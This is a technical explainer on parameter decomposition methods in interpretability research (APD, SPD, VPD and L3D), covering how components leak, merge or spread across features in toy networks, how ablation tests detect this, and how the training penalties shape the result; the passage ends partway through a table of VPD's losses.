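In SPD's version of the test, where only the reading strengths come from a single piece, Bushnaq and colleagues found that all 5,000 feature-neuron pairs in the one-layer network closely matched the target. The match was also close in a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons. In a two-layer network, the contributions were slightly but systematically too large, and they could not explain why. This version also takes a maximum, so it does not show which other features the same piece of W_in might read.

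### Checking every pair of feature and component

The remedy is to keep the values for all pairs of feature and component, not only the largest one for each feature. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for SPD's causal importance values. They gave the network one input feature at a time, at a value of 0.75, and recorded the predicted importance of every subcomponent in a table with a row for each feature and a column for each subcomponent. To make the table readable, they ordered the columns by going through the features in order and giving each one the remaining subcomponent with the highest importance for it. In a clean matrix, all values off the diagonal should be close to zero, and any large one marks a subcomponent that the network supposedly needs for a second feature.

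With a well-chosen penalty, the table for W_in had values only on the diagonal. In a similar check on the same network, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted inputs 5, 10 and 15. Their method returned exactly three subcomponents for W_in, one for each input, and none became active on the other inputs.

The values in such a table are predictions, however, and a subcomponent may contain weights from other mechanisms that are too weak for the predictor to detect. The table also covers only one value of each feature. This network's inputs range from −1 to 1, and a subcomponent could be needed for one feature when it is positive and for another when it is negative. Finally, sorting the columns produces something like a diagonal from almost any table, so the diagonal is weak evidence unless there is little elsewhere in the table.

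One could also build the table from the weights, by calculating how strongly each piece of W_in reads every feature. This would avoid relying on the predictor but would require a baseline, because the feature directions in this network overlap by about 0.03. A piece that reads exactly along e_i therefore also picks up a little of the 99 other features. Squared and summed, these amounts come to about 0.1, as much as a single 30 percent leak from one other feature, so the total off-target share is about 9 percent in both cases. The size of the largest single off-target entry distinguishes them.

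### Removing half of the components

None of these comparisons measure how removing a component changes the output. Braun and colleagues tested this in the experiment that led them to report secondary features, where they ablated half of APD's components at a time. They modeled it on causal scrubbing, in which researchers disrupt the parts of a network that should not matter if their hypothesis is true. Braun and colleagues call a run "scrubbed" if they keep the components responsible for the features in the input, and "anti-scrubbed" if they ablate those components. The error is the squared difference between the ablated model's output and the target network's.

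When input 42 was the only feature present, the scrubbed runs barely changed the shape of the output. Over the whole data distribution, the anti-scrubbed errors were larger than the scrubbed ones, but both error distributions had two peaks.

The leak between features a and b shows how two peaks can arise. Suppose that only feature b is present, and that P_b, its component, holds 70 percent of its weights in both matrices while P_a, the component for feature a, holds the other 30 percent. A scrubbed run always keeps P_b but removes P_a about half the time. The error is near zero when P_a is kept. Removing P_a reduces the function's output to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its correct value, so if the correct value is 1, the squared error is 0.51² ≈ 0.26. There is no intermediate case, so the errors for this feature form two groups of about the same size.

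An anti-scrubbed run always removes P_b and keeps P_a about half the time. When the run keeps P_a, P_a produces 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the proper output, so the squared error is 0.83, compared with 1 when the run removes both.

By this calculation, the two anti-scrubbed peaks should lie close together unless the leak is large. With a leak of 10 percent, they would be at 0.98 and 1, which are hard to tell apart. The two peaks may also arise because half of the inputs are negative. The ReLU function being computed is zero for those inputs, so removing the responsible component should do little harm even in a clean decomposition. The scrubbed runs are better evidence, because removing unrelated components in a clean decomposition should do little harm whatever the sign of the input.

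A simple version of the experiment could use the peaks to estimate the number of leaky components, which Braun and colleagues do not do. Suppose every input had a single positive feature and each leaked function had its missing part in one other component. The share of scrubbed runs in the upper peak would then be about half the share of functions with a leak. For example, if 20 of the 100 functions had leaked, about 10 percent of the runs would have a high error.

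The test cannot distinguish leakage from spreading, because it responds to any part of a function that lies outside the responsible component. APD started with 130 components for 100 functions, and a spare component that holds 30 percent of one function would produce the same two peaks as leakage. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the component whose removal causes the error has a feature of its own.

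A full merger, in which one component contains the complete computations for features a and b, passes the test if the researchers count the component as responsible for both. They then keep it whenever either feature is present, so the error stays low. However, removing the component to delete feature a would also delete feature b.

Leaks spread thinly over many components are also hard to detect. Suppose that P_b holds 80 percent of the weights for feature b and that ten other components hold 2 percent each. Removing a random half takes out about five of these ten and gives a squared error of about 0.04. Because the number removed is usually close to five, the errors form one peak rather than two. Removing all ten would raise the error to 0.13, but this happens in only about one run in a thousand. Braun and colleagues suspected this kind of leakage, with small amounts of many mechanisms,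 in the toy model of superposition, and a test with random halves is poorly suited to finding it.

Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter than this test because it covers every combination of unneeded components, and 99 such components have about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that no one applying SPD before then had measured the error under ablations chosen to do the most harm.

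### Keeping only one component

Braun and colleagues refer readers to an appendix that is meant to quantify how much components represent secondary features, but it contains neither a count of the leaky components nor an estimate of how much each had absorbed. Its experiment is still useful because it covers the extreme case, which random halves almost never produce.

They ran the decomposed network on inputs with exactly one feature, once using only the component with the largest estimated effect and once using as many components as in training, an average of 1.28 per input. They compared each output with the target network's, separately for each of the 100 features, over 100,000 samples.

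With the usual number of components, the error was low for every feature. With only one component, it was large for a "non-negligible subset" of the features. Features with a higher one-component error tended to use more components on average in training, which fits the explanation that part of their computation was outside that one component.

This experiment removes every component except one, so it would detect the thinly spread leak above at its full error of 0.13. But it directly measures how much of a function is missing from that function's main component. The missing part could be in another feature's main component, which would be leakage, or in a spare component, which would be spreading. The experiment also counts the number of affected features, not the number of leaky components, and one leaky component could hold parts of several features.

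Like the others, this experiment has difficulty detecting full mergers. A merged component easily passes the one-component rule because it is enough on its own for either feature. When Braun and colleagues lowered APD's average number of active components to one per input, fewer features had a large error under this rule, even though full mergers became more common.

### Two layers, and a network built by hand

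Braun and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network with the same 100 functions but two layers of 25 neurons each. Each component now had to collect the weights for one function from both layers. For every function, they again found a component that used the right neurons. More components represented two functions than in the one-layer network, but the scrubbed and anti-scrubbed errors looked similar, as one would expect because components that fully merge two functions pass this test. They again don't report how many components were affected.

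They knew the true mechanisms most exactly in a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its input is a number x between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which is on 5 percent of the time. Each bit switches on one function of x, a random mixture of a sine and a cosine, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. Every function has ten neurons of its own, typically spread over two layers. Since no two functions share a neuron, each nonzero weight belongs to exactly one function, and one can check a component weight by weight.

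The four components that APD returned mostly contained the weights of one function each, and with only the selected components active, the network's output was almost identical to the original. But the components' weights had two kinds of error. First, some weights that are zero in the original network were nonzero in the components. If the components sum to the original, these stray weights must cancel one another, so they do harm only when someone removes one component and keeps the others. Second, two functions were each missing their output weights in one of the two layers from their own component, and these weights seemed to have moved into other components.

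The second error is leakage in the strict sense, and comparing outputs alone would not have revealed it. A component that has absorbed another function's output weights carries part of that function's computation, and removing the component would disconnect some of that function's neurons from the output.

How often such errors occur is unknown. APD was especially hard to train on this network, and small changes in its settings led to very different results. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the run they show from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions.

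## Choosing how components are selected during training

During training, a decomposition method selects the components the network needs on each input, then adjusts the components based on that selection. The selection rule therefore affects which leaks raise the loss and which do not. APD sets the average number of active components in advance and selects those with the largest estimated effect on the output. SPD learns how far it can ablate each piece on each input.

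### How APD selects components

For each batch of inputs, APD goes through four steps.

1. It runs the target network and calculates the gradient of every output with respect to the weights. From the gradient, it estimates how much each output would change without component P_c, and it combines these estimates into a single number, the attribution:

   A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² )

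2. It ranks all the attributions in the batch and selects the largest, up to an average of k components per input. This rule is called batch top-k. An input with three features can use three components, and an input with no features can use none.

3. It runs the network again with only the selected components, which is called the sparse forward pass. The difference between this output and the target network's output is the minimality loss.

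4. It adds a simplicity penalty, the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of every matrix in the selected components.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which measure its size along separate directions. APD's smooth substitute for the rank is the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power p, which is a power of the Schatten norm. If p is below 1, two singular values of 0.5 add more to this sum than one of 1, so minimizing it favors low rank. The total loss also includes the faithfulness loss.

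For the compressed-computation networks, Braun and colleagues also trained the sparse forward pass to reproduce the neurons' activations, because matching the output alone might allow a different computation. But they did not want to match every hidden activation. In theory, unused components add noise to the neurons' inputs and the nonlinearity removes it, so a good decomposition need not reproduce that noise. They describe the right balance as an open problem.

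### How the budget affects a leak

In the running example, P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂ and P₂ = 0.7 Z₂. When feature 2 is present alone at value 1, the target network's output for it is 0.69. If APD can select two components for this input, it selects P₁ and P₂, which together produce exactly 0.69. The minimality loss is then zero and does nothing to remove the leak. If APD can select only one, it selects P₂, which has the larger attribution. The output falls to 0.18, giving a squared error of 0.26 that training can reduce by changing the components.

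This error disappears if the remaining 30 percent of Z₂ moves into P₂, which gives the clean decomposition, or if P₂'s 70 percent moves into P₁, which gives a full merger. The sparse forward pass trains only the selected component, so the larger share, here P₂'s, is likely to grow. If P₁ had held 60 percent of Z₂ early in training, APD would have selected P₁ for feature 2 and trained it to take over the rest. The simplicity penalty penalizes the merger, but to undo it, training must pass through states where neither component is enough on its own.

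This explanation is inferred from the loss, but it fits the increase in full mergers that Braun and colleagues saw when they lowered the budget from 1.28 components per input to 1.

They chose 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more features than selected components. Each input contains one feature on average, so a batch of 2,048 inputs contains about 2,048 features, while 2,621 components are selected. The roughly 570 extra components are those with the next-largest attributions, and they are likely to include components that hold part of a strong feature's function. In this network, a component's attribution is roughly proportional to its share of the function times the strength of the feature. A component with 30 percent of the function for a feature at full strength therefore ranks above the proper component of any feature weaker than 0.3.

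Their explanation for the mergers is that, with a budget of 1, many batches contain more features than places, so it helps to put two functions into one component. This probably explains only part of the effect. A merged component saves a place only when both of its features are present in the same input, which happens for a given pair once in 10,000 inputs. Even if all 100 functions merged into 50 pairs, they would save only about ten places per batch of 2,048, while the average shortage in batches with too many features is about 36. Half of the features are also negative, where the ReLU function is zero, so the network hardly needs their components. The growth of the larger share does not depend on a shortage of places.

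For the toy model of superposition with five features, Braun and colleagues list a budget of 0.211 components per input, or 432 per batch of 2,048 inputs. A batch contains 512 active features on average, but the weakest do not need a component because the ReLU sets their outputs to zero. With the biases of the running example, this happens to every feature with a value below 0.31. About 353 features would then need a component, leaving nearly 80 places in the budget for leaked shares.

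For the 40-feature version, the listed budget is one component per input, although two features are present on average. A budget this low could favor mergers, while the simplicity penalty, weighted at 20 in this experiment, works against them. The published scores, MMCS and ML2R, cannot show which effect was stronger because a full merger scores perfectly on both.

### When the simplicity penalty rewards a leak

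The simplicity penalty can favor a leak. APD applies the penalty only to the components it selects for a given input, so the penalty falls when part of a mechanism moves from its selected component to an unselected one.

In the running example, P₁ has singular values of about 1.00 and 0.28, so its penalty is 1.29 if p = 1. P₂ has a penalty of 0.70. If the network receives feature 1 alone and then feature 2 alone, and APD selects one component each time, the total penalty is 1.99 for the leaky decomposition and 2.00 for the clean one. The penalty therefore does not discourage the leak. A leak lowers the total more when the two directions overlap more. For features 1 and 3, whose directions are 144 degrees apart, moving a tenth of Z₃ into P₁ lowers the total by about 2 percent. With p = 0.9, the total for the leak between features 1 and 2 is 2.05, so the penalty discourages it.

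Braun and colleagues used p = 1 for the small model, and its columns came out a tenth too short. Other components then have to supply the missing weight, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude in the SPD paper that APD's aims of faithfulness and simplicity conflicted.

Setting p below 1 reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. The version with 40 features used p = 0.9, and its columns were still 6.5 percent too short.

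### Errors in the attributions

The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the weights, but an ablation is a large change. With feature 2 alone in the running example, the gradient predicts that removing P₁ will lower the output by 0.6 and removing P₂ will lower it by 1.4. The actual reductions are 0.51 and 0.69. The order is right, which is enough to select P₂ over P₁, but the estimate for P₂ is about twice the true effect and exceeds the entire output.

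The gradient can also miss an effect completely. In the balanced leak from the previous section, when only feature 2 is present in the input, removing P₁ raises the output for feature 3 from 0 to 0.21. The ReLU for that output is off in the intact network, so the gradient there is zero. The attribution of P₁ includes only the change at output 2, which is less than half as large.

Braun and colleagues expected a similar problem in language models, where the softmax in an attention layer can saturate, so small changes in its input have almost no effect. The gradient is then close to zero even for weights that matter. Such errors can cause leakage. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if APD selects the wrong component for an input, the sparse forward pass trains that component to compute the function.

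### Remedies within APD

Braun and colleagues suggested several remedies, of which limiting components to rank one in each layer has the best evidence. This limit dealt with both mergers and spreading in the two-layer network, even with the loose budget of 1.28. Without it, they had to choose between the two faults when they set the budget.

They also tried replacing the fixed budget with a penalty on the attributions, the sum of |A_c(x)|^p. It worked less well than top-k in early experiments, for reasons they did not know, and they did not pursue it. An attribution is proportional to the size of a component, so P₁ and P₂ have 30 and 70 percent of the clean component's attribution on feature 2. With p = 1, the leaky and clean decompositions therefore receive the same penalty. The leaky decomposition receives a larger penalty only if p is below 1. With p = 0.5, its penalty is 1.38 times that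 of the clean one.

Two proposed ways to improve the attributions are to use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path from the ablated to the intact network, and to learn a mask for each component on each input. SPD uses learned masks.

### How SPD selects subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents u_c v_cᵀ. For each subcomponent, it also trains a small neural network that predicts the causal importance g from a single number, v_c·a, where a is the activation vector that enters the matrix. This number measures how much of a the subcomponent reads.

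For every input, SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

m = g + (1 − g) r.

The mask lies between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays whole. If g = 0, any mask from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the network has to give the right output whether the subcomponent is whole, partly ablated or absent.

SPD then minimizes four losses. The first is the faithfulness loss, as in APD. The second compares the output of the fully masked network with the target's output. The third does the same with only one layer masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The fourth penalizes the sum of g^p over all subcomponents. Without this penalty, SPD could set every importance to 1 and never ablate anything.

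SPD needs no simplicity penalty because each subcomponent already has rank one. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this avoids the shrinkage found in APD. The importance values can shrink a little, but this does less harm because a value of 0.95 only means that one may ablate up to 5 percent of the subcomponent. Training sends gradients through nearly all the subcomponents on every input, so a subcomponent that SPD has wrongly marked as unimportant can still recover. In APD, an unselected component receives no training signal from the sparse forward pass.

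The running example shows how the new penalty works if we ignore the limit on rank. When only feature 2 is active, ablating either P₁ or P₂ would change the output, so both need an importance close to 1. The penalty is about 2, compared with 1 for the clean decomposition. When a mechanism is divided between two components, importance does not fall in proportion as attribution does, because each part is still necessary. SPD can therefore use values of p above 1.

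The next table compares the penalties for four decompositions from the earlier sections. The second and third columns assume that APD selects one component per input and that p = 1. The totals are for two inputs, feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone.

| Decomposition | APD: squared error for feature 2 | APD: total simplicity penalty | SPD: total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
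| Partial leak: P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂; P₂ = 0.7 Z₂ | 0.26 | 1.99 | 3 |
| Full merger: P₁ = Z₁ + Z₂; P₂ = 0 | 0 | 3.95 | 2 |
| Spreading: P₁ = Z₁; two further components, 0.3 Z₂ and 0.7 Z₂ | 0.26 | 1.70 | 3 |

SPD penalizes the partial leak and the spreading more than the clean decomposition, but it penalizes the full merger and the clean decomposition equally. Only the rank limit excludes the merger Z₁ + Z₂, so SPD has no comparable protection against a rank-one merger.

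The penalty can also leave small shares undetected. For the five-feature model, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each loss on the masked output a weight of 1 and the importance penalty a weight of 0.003. Suppose that a second subcomponent holds a small share s of feature 2's mechanism, and that feature 2 has value 1. If SPD sets the second subcomponent's importance to zero, the random masks add a loss of roughly 0.53 s². Raising its importance reduces this loss but increases the penalty. By this estimate, total loss is lowest at an importance of zero for any share below about 5 percent, so a subcomponent with zero importance for a feature can still hold a small part of that feature's mechanism. The limit is higher when feature 2 is weaker.

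The importance predictor is also limited because it uses only the activation along one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that whether an input needs a subcomponent may sometimes depend on later layers. The predictor would then mark the subcomponent as needed too often. This false marking could happen even if the weights themselves are clean.

### Choosing the weight of the importance penalty

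SPD no longer needs a budget, but users still have to choose the weight of the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues tested five penalty weights on the compressed-computation network and compared the resulting tables of importance values.

At the two lowest penalty values, many subcomponents of the input matrix W_in had high importance for the same feature. Some of these may be falsely marked as important, because a weak penalty puts little pressure on the predictor to lower the importance of subcomponents that the network does not need.

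The middle value gave the split described earlier, with one subcomponent of W_in for each feature and 50 subcomponents of the output matrix W_out. W_out has rank 50, so it can't be built from fewer.

At the two highest penalty values, SPD split W_out into about one piece per feature. Each piece's importance was well below 1 for its main feature and small for other features, and the error was high. Under a heavy penalty, SPD can reduce its total loss by accepting some error in exchange for lower importance, so it no longer keeps every piece that affects the output.

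Too low a penalty therefore resembles too large a budget in APD, since both let several components serve one feature. To detect too high a penalty, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend checking that at least some subcomponents have an importance of 1 on most inputs. They also suggest estimating how much interference the unused mechanisms should cause and checking that the masked network's error is no larger.

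Bushnaq and colleagues expect that any penalty above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one if training had no noise and unused mechanisms caused no interference. Real networks in superposition do have interference, so the penalty has to be small enough to preserve the mechanisms and large enough to filter out the noise. They say the penalty needs much less precise tuning than k.

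### Are SPD's components cleaner?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that SPD's masks are free of APD's secondary features, based mainly on the importance values at the middle setting and on the close match in how the neurons are used. They did not repeat the ablation of random halves that revealed the problem in APD.

SPD's training provides a partial substitute, because it constantly ablates unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, so a large leak would raise the loss. In the running example, if P₁ wrongly had an importance of zero for feature 2, random masks on P₁ would produce an average squared error of about 0.09, compared with 0.13 if P₁ were removed half of the time. A low error on the masked network is therefore evidence against large leaks of this kind. But an average over all inputs can hide a few leaky subcomponents. In APD, two peaks in the distribution of errors revealed the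 leaks, and the SPD paper contains no comparable distribution.

The two results also differ in what counts as a component. Each APD component contained its own part of W_out, and a secondary feature could have been in that part. SPD treats W_out as one shared block, so the pieces of that block may affect many features without counting as leaky. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the new treatment of W_out, and the ablation test on APD does not show which matrix contained the secondary features. To compare the methods fairly, one could keep W_out intact in both decompositions and ablate only the parts of W_in.

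Another advantage of the one-layer experiment was that Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 100 subcomponents per matrix, exactly the number of features. Once every feature had its own subcomponent of W_in, none were left over to hold extra shares of a feature. APD had 130 components in the corresponding experiment.

The networks with more layers provide a harder test, because SPD had many spare subcomponents:

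| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 102 |
| Neurons per layer | 25 | 17 |
| Subcomponents available per matrix | 400 | 500 |
| Components found in the input matrices | 100, one per feature | 102, one per feature |
| Component found in the output matrices | one, of rank 50 | one, of rank 51 |

For each feature, SPD found subcomponents in the input matrices of the different layers that together form one component. Bushnaq and colleagues could group them easily because they knew the features. The subcomponents of the output matrices were active together for all features and formed one block across the layers. APD had produced more components with two functions in the two-layer network than in the one-layer network, and it struggled with deeper networks. SPD's importance values show no such mergers in the input matrices.

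These results make it unlikely that the clean masks in the one-layer network were due only to the exact number of subcomponents. However, the results depended on the random seed (the random numbers training starts with). Bushnaq and colleagues do not say how often training failed, and they did not run the ablation test on these networks.

### Selecting directions by their gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) also uses batch top-k, but its method, L3D, reconstructs gradients. For a pair of inputs, L3D computes the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the distance between the two outputs. It learns a set of directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any pair. Batch top-k selects the directions with the largest coefficients,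 up to a fixed budget.

APD, SPD and L3D all look for directions in parameter space that the network uses only on some inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than the weights, and that its subnetworks can have a rank above one.

L3D's subnetworks do not have to sum to the original weights, so if a mechanism is too weak in one subnetwork, the missing part need not leak into another. L3D can still return a direction that mixes two mechanisms, but looking for the missing weights will not reveal the mixture.

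Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on the toy model of superposition with five features and two hidden dimensions. The method found one rank-one subnetwork for each feature, with directions almost parallel to the original ones. The gradient reconstruction error was 19 percent, which they attribute to interference on inputs with several features.

They then moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time. Changing the subnetwork for feature 1 mostly affected inputs that contained feature 1, with a small effect on inputs whose features interfere with it. That small effect is not necessarily leakage, because a clean component can also produce one. In the running example, increasing the clean component Z₁ by 10 percent produces an output of about 0.03 for feature 1 when only feature 2 is present, because the directions overlap and the bias no longer removes all the interference. Researchers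 who use this kind of test to look for leakage need to know how large the effect would be for a clean component.

### Too few components for the mechanisms

Having too few components can also cause mixing. A similar effect, called feature hedging, occurs in sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. If the dictionary has too few directions and some features are correlated, a direction for one feature can include part of another.

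Suppose the dictionary has a direction for feature 1 but none for feature 2, and feature 2 is present at equal strength in half of the inputs with feature 1. If the autoencoder switches on its direction at a fixed strength whenever feature 1 is present, the squared error is lowest when the direction is w₁ + 0.5 w₂. The autoencoder then adds half of feature 2 every time, a compromise between the inputs with feature 2 and those without it. If the two features never occurred together, mixing them would only increase the error.

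In parameter decomposition, having too few components can cause mixing even without correlation. If APD had only four components for the five-feature model, the faithfulness loss would push the fifth mechanism into the other four, even if its feature never occurred together with theirs. Correlation would increase the mixing, because a merged component takes up one place in APD's budget instead of two whenever both features are present. In SPD, merging lowers the total importance on the same inputs, provided that the merged mechanism fits into a rank-one matrix.

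The number of available components can also fall during training. Braun and colleagues found that APD's components often "die", meaning that no training input activates them any longer. They therefore started with 130 components for the 100 functions in one layer and 200 for the two-layer network.

Another way to deal with a shortage of components is to provide a place for everything that has no component of its own. VPD's remainder terms can hold weights that the subcomponents miss. In Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method, a high-rank catch-all component handles all data outside the chosen task, so the other components do not have to absorb the rest of the network. They report that the method recovers reproducible and mechanistically faithful circuits in language models, and that they used it to extract a part of one model that processes only CSS, the language for styling web pages. The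 catch-all mixes many mechanisms by design. Checking for leakage would require testing whether it still contains part of the chosen mechanisms and whether the chosen components affect other data.

No published work appears to test feature hedging in parameter components. In the main toy experiments with APD and SPD, features occur independently, and where the papers list the number of components, there are at least as many components as features. A direct test would vary the correlation between two features and the number of components, and measure how much of one mechanism ends up in the component for the other.

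## Separating unrelated computations that share one rank-one component

SPD and VPD limit each subcomponent to rank one, so no subcomponent can equal Z₁ + Z₂ in the five-feature model, but this limit still allows some other mixtures. The sum u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ generally has rank two, but it has rank one if both pieces write along the same line (u₁ parallel to u₂) or read along the same line (v₁ parallel to v₂).

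### Opposite directions

Suppose that a toy model of superposition writes two of its features along opposite directions, u and −u, where u has length one. Let e₁ be the list with a 1 in position 1 and zeros elsewhere, and e₂ the list with a 1 in position 2. The two mechanisms are Z₁ = u e₁ᵀ and Z₂ = −u e₂ᵀ, and their sum is

Z₁ + Z₂ = u(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ.

This matrix maps the input to (x₁ − x₂)u, so it still has rank one. With zero biases, the model's outputs for the two features are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so the model reproduces either feature perfectly when the other is absent. A single subcomponent can therefore contain both mechanisms in full, and ablating it to delete feature 1 also deletes feature 2.

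The directions don't have to be exactly opposite. If they are 170 degrees apart, the best rank-one approximation to Z₁ + Z₂ still contains more than 99 percent of its squared weights. For the most widely separated pairs in the pentagon, which are 144 degrees apart, it contains about 90 percent.

Bushnaq and colleagues noticed suspicious subcomponents in some VPD decompositions that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the incoming activation. The merged component behaves like them. Its reading direction is e₁ − e₂, which has a positive inner product with feature 1 and a negative one with feature 2.

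A component that responds to both signs is not always a fault, though. Suppose the model also has an identity matrix between its two halves. Both features pass through it along the same line, in opposite directions, so both need the component u uᵀ. That component cannot be split so that a part can be ablated for feature 1 but kept for feature 2. A component should be called mixed only if it can be split into parts that can be ablated separately.

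Such a split can exist even if both parts read the same direction. If one decomposed the model's second matrix, Wᵀ, on its own, the mechanisms for the two features would be e₁uᵀ and −e₂uᵀ, which both read along u but write to different outputs. When only feature 1 is present, −e₂uᵀ writes a negative number to output 2, which the ReLU sets to zero. Ablating −e₂uᵀ therefore changes nothing, so the two mechanisms are separate.

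The penalty on causal importance, the predicted need for a subcomponent on a given input, does not favor the split. If the features never occur together, one component is necessary on each input whether or not the mechanisms are merged. If they do occur together, merging lowers the penalty. In the extreme case, both features are present at equal strength. The merged component's activation is then zero, so ablating it has no effect. The separate mechanisms cancel each other, so removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, and VPD's definition counts both as necessary. The penalty is therefore 0 for the merged component and 2 for the separate ones.

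### Sixty-four circuits in eight components

Bushnaq and colleagues use a hand-designed network to show how far this can go. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes how to fit many small circuits into one network when each input uses exactly one of them. The design divides each layer's neurons into blocks. Each input consists of the data to process and a code that specifies two blocks, i and j. The network loads the data into block i, and the code for j adds a huge negative bias to every block of the next layer except block j. Only block j can then be active, so the weights from i to j affect the result only when the input specifies that pair. The following layer sends the data back from j to i, and the data continues to alternate between the two blocks in later layers.

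Eight blocks give 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, and each pair can have its own circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues give the layer width as 21 neurons. The formula in *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives 19 for blocks of one neuron each (eight neurons for the data and eleven for the codes), but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

In the simplest version, with one neuron per block, the circuit from block i to block j is a single weight in column i and row j of the 8 × 8 matrix between the two layers. A matrix with one nonzero entry has rank one, so there are 64 rank-one mechanisms. The eight circuits that start at block i fill column i, and a matrix with one nonzero column also has rank one. A decomposition can therefore replace the 64 components with eight, one for each column. It could equally use the eight rows, which group the circuits by the block where they end.

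The eight columns are as good as the 64 circuits by every standard discussed so far. They add up to the same weights and have the same rank. Exactly one column is necessary on each input, because the other seven read inactive neurons. But each column contains eight circuits, seven of which do nothing on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that VPD's importance penalty alone would not favor separating the circuits.

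### A penalty on frequent use

The merged components differ from the separate ones in how often the network needs them. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of |g|^p over all the tokens in a training batch, where g is the subcomponent's causal importance and a token is a word or piece of a word. If g is always 0 or 1, s is simply the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is necessary. Before division by the number of tokens in the batch, the two penalties on a subcomponent are

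importance penalty: s

frequency penalty: s × log₂(1 + s).

Suppose computations A and B are each necessary on eight tokens. The next table compares one component that contains both with two components that contain one each.

| | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens, one merged component | 16 | 16 log₂(17) ≈ 65 |
| Different tokens, two components | 16 | 2 × 8 log₂(9) ≈ 51 |
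| Same tokens, one merged component | 8 | 8 log₂(9) ≈ 25 |
| Same tokens, two components | 16 | 2 × 8 log₂(9) ≈ 51 |

The frequency penalty favors separating A and B when they occur on different tokens and merging them when they always occur together. In the ping-pong network, if a batch of 512 inputs uses each circuit eight times, the total frequency penalty is about 1,620 for the 64 separate components and about 3,080 for the eight columns.

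Between these extremes, the result depends on the overlap. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty. With these weights, the merged component in the example incurs the same total penalty as the separate ones once A and B share two of their eight tokens. For computations that are each necessary on 1,000 tokens, the totals are equal at an overlap of about 14 percent. The frequency penalty therefore discourages only mixtures of computations that rarely occur together. Two unrelated computations that often occur in the same kind of text, such as program code, could still end up in one component.

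The incentive to split is also fairly weak. VPD's batches contained 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. If a merged component is necessary on 1 percent of these tokens, splitting it into two components, each needed half as often, reduces the total penalty by about a tenth. The component will stay merged if splitting it makes the output even slightly harder to reproduce.

The incentive to separate computations nearly disappears when they are rare, because the formula counts uses within a single batch. Suppose A and B each occur once in a million tokens, independently of each other. Most batches contain neither, and almost none contain both. In a batch with only one of them, the merged and separate decompositions have the same penalty. The average gain per use from separating A and B is therefore about a fiftieth of the gain for frequent computations. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent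 as alive if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so some of the components they report could be this rare.

The ablations prevent the frequency penalty from encouraging the opposite fault, feature splitting, for a true rank-one mechanism u vᵀ. If the mechanism is split into two components of 0.5 u vᵀ each, both are necessary whenever the whole is, so splitting doubles both the importance penalty and the number of components that incur the frequency penalty.

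Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the logarithmic form mainly by trial and error, but they also give an argument for it from description length. Suppose a component's weights are stored with b bits of precision, so that the rounding error δ is proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Suppose also that a small error δ changes the output by an amount proportional to δⁿ on every token where the component is necessary, and has no effect elsewhere. The total change is then proportional to s × 2⁻ⁿᵇ. To keep it below a fixed limit, b must grow as log₂(s)/n, so components that are used more often need more precise weights. If the weights are sent once for each use, the number of bits required includes a term proportional to s × log₂(s). With n = 2, for example, doubling the frequency of use adds half a bit to every weight.

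The argument assumes that every component is equally sensitive to errors and that errors do no harm where the importance is zero. It supports only the general shape of the penalty, so users still have to choose the penalty's weight relative to the other losses.

### Telling the parts apart

A frequency penalty can separate two computations only if the importance predictor can detect when each one is necessary. SPD predicts a subcomponent's importance from a single number, which measures how strongly the subcomponent reads the incoming activations. In the ping-pong network, all eight circuits that start at block i read the same neuron, so this number is the same for all of them, up to scale. The block where the circuit ends depends on a code stored in other neurons, but the predictor doesn't receive that code, so SPD would have to mark all eight circuits as necessary whenever block i is active.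 Merging them would then reduce the number of necessary components from eight to one.

VPD replaces these small predictors with one transformer that receives the activations entering every decomposed matrix, at every position in the text, and predicts all the importance values together. This transformer could learn to use the code to distinguish the eight circuits. The mixtures u(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ and (e₁ − e₂)uᵀ don't need this change, because the number that SPD uses already distinguishes their parts.

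VPD also disallows negative masks. In SPD, importance values could fall slightly below zero, so a mask could add a subcomponent with its sign reversed. Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. They also report that preventing these masks largely removes the splitting that SPD produced when the importance penalty was too heavy. That splitting included the division of W_out in the compressed-computation network into about one piece per feature, so this division is weaker evidence about the structure of W_out than it seemed.

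### What the ablations expose

VPD trains with five losses. The last column of the table shows whether each one favors separating a rank-one mixture of two computations that never occur together.

| Loss | Weight | What it measures | Favors separation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Output error under masks chosen to do harm | no |
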